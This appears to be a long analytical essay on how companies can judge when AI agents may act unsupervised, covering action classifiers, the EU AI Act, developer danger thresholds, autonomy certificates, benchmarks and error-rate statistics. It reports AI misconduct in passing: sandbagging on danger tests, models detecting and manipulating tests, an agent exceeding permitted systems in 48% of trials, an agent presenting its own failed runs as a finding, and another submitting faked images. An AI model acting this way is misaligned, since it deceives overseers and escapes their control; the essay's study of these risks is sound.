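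The choice of agent still matters when something checks its actions. Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's check. Even with that check, the attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against the Claude models with no check. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

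### Harmless actions and poor decisions

A check on actions is designed to stop damage, but an agent can do its job badly without damaging anything. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counted 6,973 changes to Django, a widely used framework for building websites, that had passed the project's tests. Stricter checking found that 1,162 of them (16.7%) were wrong. In auto mode, edits like these would normally skip the classifier because they are reversible, but a developer can reverse a mistake only after noticing it.

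The subscription company would have the same trouble with refunds. If its agent misreads the policy and refunds $40 to a customer who isn't entitled to it, the payment looks like a correct one. To catch the mistake, the checker would have to know the policy and judge the claim, and the company would then need to test the checker on refund decisions.

The criteria also suit coding better than office work. A coding agent can do much of its work inside one folder with a complete history. An agent that answers customers sends messages outside the company all day, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. A strict check would delay almost every reply, and the company would learn little about whether replies were correct from a check loose enough to let them through. Checking each action works much better for account closures, because they are rare, destructive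 and easy to recognise.

Harm can also build up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines actions that are each allowed but together produce a forbidden result. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder in the morning and make the folder public in the afternoon. A checker that reviewed each step without seeing earlier ones could approve both. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that agents can respect every permission boundary and still do more than the task required.

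Many important choices in coding never appear as a risky action. A poor choice of method, for example, may be carried out entirely through edits that are each harmless. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it.

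Agents catch some of these problems by asking questions. In the February study, Claude stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such pauses an important kind of oversight. However, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This saves the user time but removes some chances for a person to correct a bad plan.

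The company could instead ask people to approve decisions and leave the individual actions to a classifier. A randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gives reason for caution, despite the encouragingly high rejection rate for plans. Fifty analysts used a coding agent to study data and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

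Both options were reasonable, so the trial doesn't show how often the analysts would have accepted a bad one. But more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Clerks who approve an agent's refund decisions after reading its reasons may be just as sure that they judged the claims independently. The company would learn more if some clerks decided the same claims before seeing the agent's answers.

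## The case for requiring both a model-wide check and a task test

A company can require evidence about both the model and the task. The model would first have to pass a check for dangers that could arise in any product, such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving the people who supervise it. The agent built on that model would then have to pass a competence test for each use. Similarly, a surgeon needs both a medical licence and the hospital's permission to perform particular operations.

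The argument for requiring both checks is that they measure different things. Several hundred old refund claims can test whether a model understands the refund policy, but finding out whether it can break into a bank's network takes a separate hacking test. A model's dispositions, or behavioral tendencies, may also show in many kinds of task, so a company that tests only refunds could miss a bad one. It also makes sense to split the work, because the subscription company has no staff who could test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and the model's developer has never seen the company's policy or its customers.

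A model-wide check of this sort tests for particular dangers, whereas a general capability score adds up what a model does well. The models with the best scores may be the most likely to fail the check.

### Two bases for regulation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates some AI systems because of their use and some models because of their power.

The Act classifies a system as "high-risk" mainly by its provider's intended purpose. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses covered. Software that ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk no matter how accurate it is. The subscription company's agent probably doesn't, although wrongly closing an account could seriously harm a customer.

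The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to provoke harmful behaviour from it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The amount of computing is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before running any tests. A developer whose model is above this threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk.

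As of December 2026, the Act's duties for models apply, but most of its duties for high-risk uses do not. The model rules took effect in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Act also bans some uses outright. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, new bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

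The postponed rules include something close to a task-specific competence test. Providers will have to test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. They will also have to design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must fit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

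These rules don't generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage to a database, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So a high-risk agent could act unsupervised and still comply as long as somebody could step in, though that may not be enough when an action is irreversible.

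### Danger thresholds at the AI developers

The largest developers run their own model-wide checks under written safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Each framework lists capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and sets a threshold for each, but none combines the results into a single number.

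OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each domain has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives real help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and it can reach Critical by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

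Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic would consider a separate threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A further threshold, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, depends on use as well as ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so the same model could meet the threshold in one company but not in another.

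The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took a separate approach to models that might undermine human control.

Ratings can differ between domains and between models released together. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement. A threshold may also depend on more than one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in November Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest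 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

### Less access and more autonomy

A high result on a competence test is a reason to give an agent more freedom, while a high result in one of the developers' danger domains is a reason to restrict the model. Evaluators therefore have to worry mainly about overestimating the agent in a competence test and underestimating the model in a danger test. To avoid underestimating the model, they should try hard to draw out its best performance, an effort known as elicitation.

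The difference affects how they should count successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. That is the relevant figure for a cyberattack, because an attacker can keep trying, but for refunds the relevant figure is 60%, because the agent's first decision sends the money.

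A model may also deliberately underperform on a danger test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond by improving elicitation or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. In a competence test, the same caution would mean assuming a lower limit.

GPT-6 Astra shows that one improvement can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's agents for risky actions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit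 them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, said users could "delegate tasks with greater confidence" to the same model. These positions are compatible because access concerns who can use which functions, while autonomy concerns which actions need approval. The subscription company doesn't need its refund agent to be able to write attack software, and it may benefit from the model's better judgment.

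The model-wide check and the task test are harder to reconcile in security work. An agent that repairs a hospital's network becomes more useful unsupervised as it gets better at finding flaws, but it could also do more damage if an attacker took control of it or it strayed into another network. The hospital might let it test repairs alone on an isolated copy of the network, while limiting who can instruct it and what it can reach on the real one.

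OpenAI's argument for delegation also relies on evidence about a model's disposition, not just its skill. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the systems they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to released products, and Astra never did. If Astra had become a better hacker and still gone beyond those systems half the time, its skill would have been a reason to give it less autonomy.

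Developers also decide for themselves what follows from crossing a threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused some work on Astra and let the rest continue under new controls. Those controls may have been adequate, but OpenAI's own leadership makes that judgment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework by then. OpenAI still used the same domains to rate GPT-6.2 in November.

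### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy and proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may work. That body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes.

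The certificate would apply to one agent with its particular setup and environment, not to a kind of decision. If the subscription company gave its agent a new tool for deleting records, it would have to renew the certificate. If the agent already had that tool and handled refunds and closures in the same system, one certificate would cover both. The certificate would not show that the agent decides refunds correctly, because a level describes how much the agent involves its user. An agent could consult its user as promised and still misread the refund policy, so the company would also need a competence test.

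Feng and colleagues think certificates would also help developers improve their danger thresholds, some of which depend on whether a model can complete a task alone. Suppose one agent can earn money unaided and another needs a user to click "approve" once. Only the first would cross a threshold for earning money autonomously, although the two are about equally risky. This is a good reason not to count only unaided success. It also suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a low certified level as proof of low risk, since people often approve requests without reading them.

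### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance focuses on how agents are used. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, presented its framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for organisations deploying agents. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes the version published in May. That version advises organisations to assess each use by the data and outside systems the agent can reach, its level of autonomy and the complexity of the task. It then advises them to give the agent the fewest permissions it needs, introduce it gradually and keep testing it.

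Singapore's framework ties autonomy to testing only loosely. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others. Marketing-Interactive reported that the responsible authority was still developing further guidelines on how to test agents when the framework launched. A company that follows the framework can still choose its own pass mark, much as it can under the World Economic Forum's profile. Utah, by contrast, required Doctronic to get the state's approval before moving to the next phase.

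### Paying for two checks

Critics can object that requiring both checks is too burdensome. Model-wide safeguards can use a lot of computing power and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

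Holding back a whole model delays customers with harmless uses. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. A company that wants a better model for handling refunds has to wait too, even though nobody is worried about that use.

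The best reply is that the developer does most of the model-wide work once, for all its customers. If a check cost $5 million and 10,000 companies used the model, each company's share would be $500, probably much less than the cost of a good refund test. Anthropic adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't have to start again with every release. It also says regulators should try to spare smaller developers. Feng and colleagues would also speed up certificate renewal after a minor change. These replies work well for testing but less well for monitoring, because the cost of monitoring rises the more a model runs.

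### What a passed check can hide

A more serious worry is that a company will treat a passed model-wide check as proof that the model is fit for the company's own use. OpenAI's thresholds concern harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon could pass easily and still be too weak to handle refunds.

The model-wide check may also be wrong about the dangers it does cover. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic also warns in its scaling policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

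A good result for one model may not apply to the next version. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes an early variant with the outer layer of safety filters switched off. This variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biological screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so users would have had some protection anyway. The episode supports outside testing, since SecureBio found the weakness about two weeks before the release.

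Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting as if a model has crossed a threshold whenever they can't show that it hasn't. OpenAI did so with Astra in August. Anthropic decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its judgment about the threshold.

Requiring both checks also limits the damage from a false pass, because passing the model-wide check is never enough for permission. The second check adds less protection if the two tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose each check would miss a given fault 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it only 4% of the time. If the model hides the fault whenever it detects a test, both could miss it in the same 20% of cases, and the second check would add nothing.

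Two checks also reject more good agents than one. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently, together they reject 19%. The extra wrong rejections are easier to justify for account closures than for refunds.

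## How well general scores predict performance on particular work

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Epoch AI gave both models work from its own employees' jobs, Fable met about 82% of the requirements on average and Astra met 65%. A company that looked only at the index would not have expected this gap.

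### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI calls these tests the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each made one attempt at 11 tasks without human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account.

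In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI scored each result against a rubric of what it would require from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and some of their mistakes were serious. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could process, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Similarly, a refund agent could meet most of a rubric's criteria by finding the right order, reading the policy correctly and writing a polite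 reply, but still pay the wrong customer.

In November, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let an agent grade its own competence test.

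The two rounds also show that a model's index score does not always track its results on particular work. Mantell and Stewart reported index scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1 in October, when the two tied on Epoch AI's tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2 in November. If the two rounds were equally hard, Fable gained 8 points on the index and 17 on the tasks. Astra's index score must also have risen, since it roughly matched Fable's in November, but its task result stayed at 65%.

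Epoch AI removed one task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. In this small example of granting permission by task, Epoch AI relied on Fable's charts rather than its index score, and did not also hand over research design. Partial automation also makes sense if Fable still produces some bad charts.

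However, removing the chart task lowers the headline result. Had it stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, an average of 65% would have become about 68%. If evaluators remove each task once a model can do it, only tasks that no model can do will remain.

Epoch AI also set the standard itself, so the scores measure fitness for its own work more than for office work in general. Its staff were also judging systems that might replace them. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its past and current collaborators, and it built the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI. Those ties are unlikely to explain the result, which put OpenAI's model well behind Anthropic's.

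Eleven tasks with one attempt each make a small test. If the difference between two models' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be hard to explain by chance, but a 10-point gap could easily be luck.

### Strengths in different fields

A single index can hide differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown of Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but trailed it by three points in software. A company choosing between the two for coding by overall score would have picked the one with the lower software score.

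SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, found larger differences with GDPx, a benchmark it launched in November. It built the 206 tasks with 14 specialised data partners and spread them over 11 fields. According to Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, the best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with an overall score of only 12%. The best model depended heavily on the field:

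| Field | Best model at launch |
|---|---|
| Chip design, hardware design, quantitative trading | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| AI self-improvement, materials science | GPT-6 Astra |
| Software engineering, biology | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full |
| Finance, law | None, as nearly every model scored zero |

Some of these differences come from safety filters rather than skill. Kan and colleagues think Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology because its filters are weaker, and they say filters lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A security firm that wants an agent to repair networks needs to know what the agent will do and what it will refuse. Testing the finished agent on network repairs would show this, but measuring the model's underlying ability might not.

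By late November newer models had overtaken Opus. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch AI's tasks. Yet they describe Astra as bad at software engineering, where its predecessor also trailed on Epoch AI's index. They had noticed at the launch that models from the same family sometimes share strengths and weaknesses, much as Epoch AI found with "Claudiness".

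The rankings by field are shaky. If SemiAnalysis divided its tasks evenly, each field would have about 19, and a single task would move a model's score in that field by about 5 points. Astra's overall lead over Fable is only about six tasks. SemiAnalysis also chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to be most valuable, and left out government, real estate and insurance. GDPx is therefore better evidence that models perform unevenly across fields than it is a guide to which model the subscription company should buy.

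### Freelance projects

The general score is better at predicting results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built it from 240 jobs on the freelance site Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes the method. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis, and took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human graders compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share they accept.

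The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These results fit the models' index scores well. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 in October, and they did about equally well on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2, with 174, did about twice as well. The comparison covers only three models, and Anthropic published it to launch one of them. But with 240 projects, chance would typically move each rate by no more than 5 or 6 points either way, far too little to explain a 20-point lead.

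The results also depend on how evaluators set up the agents. In July, a second AI acted as a demanding client and sent the agents' work back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50, partly because Fable costs more to run. A company that gave Fable less time and no second AI to criticize its work should expect a lower rate.

METR's time horizons rely on longer software tasks being harder for agents, but according to 新智元, the length of a project was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI on the Remote Labor Index. A company therefore can't assume that an agent able to finish a day's programming can also finish a day's architectural drawing.

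### Which model is better and whether it is good enough

The index predicted which of the three models would do best on freelance work, but clients would still have rejected nearly three-fifths of the best model's projects. A company needs to know how the models rank to decide which one to try, but it also needs to know how often that model is right before letting it act unsupervised.

The company can use the formula behind Epoch AI's index to rank models on a task that no model has been tested on, but not to predict their success rates. As long as the slope α is positive, the model with the higher capability C has the higher predicted score, whatever the values of α and the difficulty D. But the predicted score itself depends on α and D, and the company can estimate them only by having models do the task.

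GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and Claude Opus 4 has 2.26. On a task with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts success rates of 96% and 93%. If the difficulty is 3, it predicts 33% and 19%. With the 10% error rate that the subscription company could tolerate on refunds in the earlier example, both models would qualify if refunds were like the easier task, but neither would if they were like the harder one.

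The Remote Labor Index reports a similar problem with using AI graders in place of human ones. The AI graders ranked the models roughly correctly but greatly overstated how often the models' work was acceptable. They gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its real automation rate of 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its real rate of 8.3%. A client relying on these graders would have chosen the better agent but trusted it far too much. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

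Benchmarks that resemble office work have the same limitation. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for tedious tasks such as updating customer records, and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, ranked Astra first on a benchmark of business workflows, with 69% to Sol's 60%. These scores give the subscription company good reason to try Astra before Sol. Both of Astra's scores are well below the 90% accuracy that refunds would require in the earlier example, but routine refunds may be much easier than the benchmark tasks. The company would have to test Astra on its own refund claims to find out.

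Even the ranking is unreliable when models are close. By the formula, the same model should win every test, but Fable and Astra each won some. A general score is therefore useful for ruling out models that are far behind. Mantell and Stewart report, for example, that models with publicly downloadable weights struggled even with Epoch AI's well-defined tasks. But among the top few models, differences between fields can matter more than a gap of a few points on the index.

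### Profiles of several abilities

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", is meant to be more informative than a single score and less laborious than a separate test of every kind of decision. It describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales, which include reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale for rating how much of the ability a task demands. Evaluators rate a large set of tasks with these rubrics, test a model on them, and measure how quickly its success falls as each demand rises. These measurements form the model's profile, which evaluators compare with the demands of a new task to predict the result.

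Handling a disputed account closure, for example, might require close attention to a long account history but no scientific knowledge. If a model owed its high general score mainly to science, that score would be a poor predictor of how well it handled closures.

The ADeLe Team tested these predictions on 15 models and scored them with AUROC. This is the probability that, given one random question a model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On new questions from tasks the method had already seen, the average was about 0.82. On tasks it had not seen, the average was about 0.80, with results from 0.73 to 0.85 depending on the model. This small drop is encouraging for a company with an unusual kind of decision.

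AUROC measures only how well a method ranks the questions a model answers correctly above those it gets wrong. A method could score well and still predict a 99% chance of success on questions that the model answers correctly 80% of the time. The subscription company could use ADeLe to identify the refund claims its agent is most likely to get wrong and have the agent escalate those. It would still need its own results to decide how many to escalate.

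The 15 models are also old. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, came out in 2024, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The benchmarks include many exam questions, which are very different from a long series of actions with tools. The team is asking other researchers to help develop new versions of ADeLe.

The team is promoting its own method, but it makes two criticisms of general indexes that seem right. An analysis of how models differ can't detect an ability that they all lack. If every current model were equally bad at recognising fraud, their fraud scores would not differ, so the analysis would not identify fraud recognition as a separate ability. The scale of an index also shifts as its developers add models and benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's figures but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's, so a company that required at least 165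 would have accepted it only on the second set.

The names of benchmarks can be misleading. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the abilities they actually measured. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine of the benchmarks had none. A company that wants an agent to decide refunds can't assume that a benchmark called "reasoning" tests the reasoning those decisions need.

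A four-axis version of Epoch AI's index, from August 2026, is a smaller change. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both. The new version therefore gives each model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark four weights, a₁ to a₄, a difficulty b, and the score g that someone could get by guessing:

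expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b).

On an exam with four options per question, g, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.25. The developers named the abilities after the benchmarks that rely most heavily on them: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks done as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The last ability is partly an artifact of missing data, because nobody had run the benchmarks that define it on the newest models.

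To test the predictions, the developers hid known scores and estimated them from the rest. The four-axis version was much more accurate than a one-number version, scoring about 1,000 points higher on a logarithmic measure, with an uncertainty of about 33. But other models' results on the same benchmark remained visible, so the test shows that the method is good at filling gaps in a table of scores, which is easier than predicting success on a task that no model has tried. ADeLe's test on unseen tasks is closer to the subscription company's situation.

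The axes are also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the developers added assumptions, such as that new releases usually improve on old ones.

The weighted sum is a particular problem when deciding whether an agent may act unsupervised, because a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. An agent that knew consumer law perfectly but confused two customers with the same name would still close the wrong account. The developers tried a formula that required a model to have all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

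### Whether the gaps will close

People who think ability is general can argue that these gaps are temporary. An Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his job in February, and the models failed every task. By October, the best models met 65% of the requirements on a larger set of tasks. The best automation rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

There is also some evidence that skills carry over to new tasks. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it at the basic difficulty to winning more than 90% of the time. The models knew a lot about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so the researchers also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with an estimated 95% for top human players.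 Prior knowledge of the first game probably doesn't explain all of its skill, but the two games are similar, and success at the sequel is weak evidence that a model can handle refunds.

Gaps in performance between tasks may not shrink as average scores rise. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than GPT-5.6 Sol on long office tasks, but worse presentation. A company that switched from Sol to Astra because of its higher general score could have ended up with worse slides.

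The remaining weaknesses may also be harder to find. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes the model as close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that no longer show up as simple errors. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access, asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was like a children's game. Fable also explained the poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but did not find any of them itself.

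These are one person's trials, and Mollick admits that some of the problems may be differences in taste or the result of vague instructions. But they fit Epoch AI's finding that models struggled most with judgment. Hong and colleagues describe a chart by Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to communicate effectively, though an Epoch AI designer made a clean one when given the same task. If these are the weaknesses that remain, a company will need skilled people to grade its tests, because a program can check whether a refund was for the right amount but probably not whether a technically correct reply will lose a loyal customer.

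Hong and colleagues expect models to reach the human standard on more tasks, and people to hand over each task as that happens. Even if models eventually reach that standard on every task, they are unlikely to do so on all of them at the same time. Fable 5.1, with an index score of 166, became good enough at basic charts while it was still failing at research design.

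## How many correct decisions show that an agent is competent

An agent that decides 250 old refund claims without a mistake may still make mistakes on new ones. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about an 8% chance of deciding all 250 correctly. A company that relies on its own test has to work out which error rates the result rules out.

### Limits on the error rate

Suppose the agent makes errors at a rate p, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n correct decisions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

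upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If an agent makes n decisions without a mistake, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on its error rate, because an agent with a higher rate would make at least one mistake in n decisions more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this limit to surgeons, some of whom claimed that no patient in their series of keyhole operations had died.

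The upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% after 250 cases without an error and 0.24% after 1,250. Under Utah's original agreement with Doctronic, physicians would have reviewed renewals for 250 patients by the end of phase 1 and 1,250 by the end of phase 2. Even if phase 1 had produced no errors, about 12 of the next 1,000 renewals could still have been wrong, and those errors would have reached the pharmacy before any review.

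When a test finds errors, the true error rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Four errors in 500 cases is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2%. Physicians in Utah flagged safety concerns about 13 of roughly 600 renewals, which gives a range of about 1.2% to 3.7%.

A two-sided 95% confidence interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of being wrong at each end, while the formula for a record with no errors puts the whole 5% at the upper end. GraphPad explains that its statistics program, Prism, keeps 2.5% at the upper end even when there are no errors, which raises the upper limit on the error rate for 250 error-free cases to about 1.5%. Either convention is fine if the company chooses it before seeing the results.

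These ranges also show how weak a pass mark can be when it applies only to the observed rate. Utah requires at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases before Nolla Health's acne agent gets less supervision. An agent with a true agreement rate of 93% would still reach 95% in about one in six tests of 200 cases. To be fairly sure that the true rate is at least 95%, Utah would have to require a higher observed rate or many more cases.

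### Choosing the size of the test

The number of cases a company needs depends on the error rate it can accept. In the earlier example of the cost rule, the subscription company could accept errors in up to 10% of refunds, so just 29 cases without an error would show that the agent meets this standard. But an agent that gets 3% of refunds wrong, well within that limit, would have only a 41% chance of deciding all 29 correctly.

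A larger test that allows some errors is less likely to fail a good agent. With 100 claims the company could allow four errors, and with 200 it could allow 12. An agent with a 10% error rate would still pass either test less than 5% of the time. The agent with a 3% error rate would pass the first test 82% of the time and the second about 99% of the time.

For account closures the error limit was 0.01%, and showing that an agent meets it takes about 30,000 error-free cases. A company that closes 200 accounts a month would need twelve and a half years of records. Discovering that an agent is unfit takes much less time. An agent that gets 0.5% of closures wrong has a 95% chance of making at least one error in the first 600.

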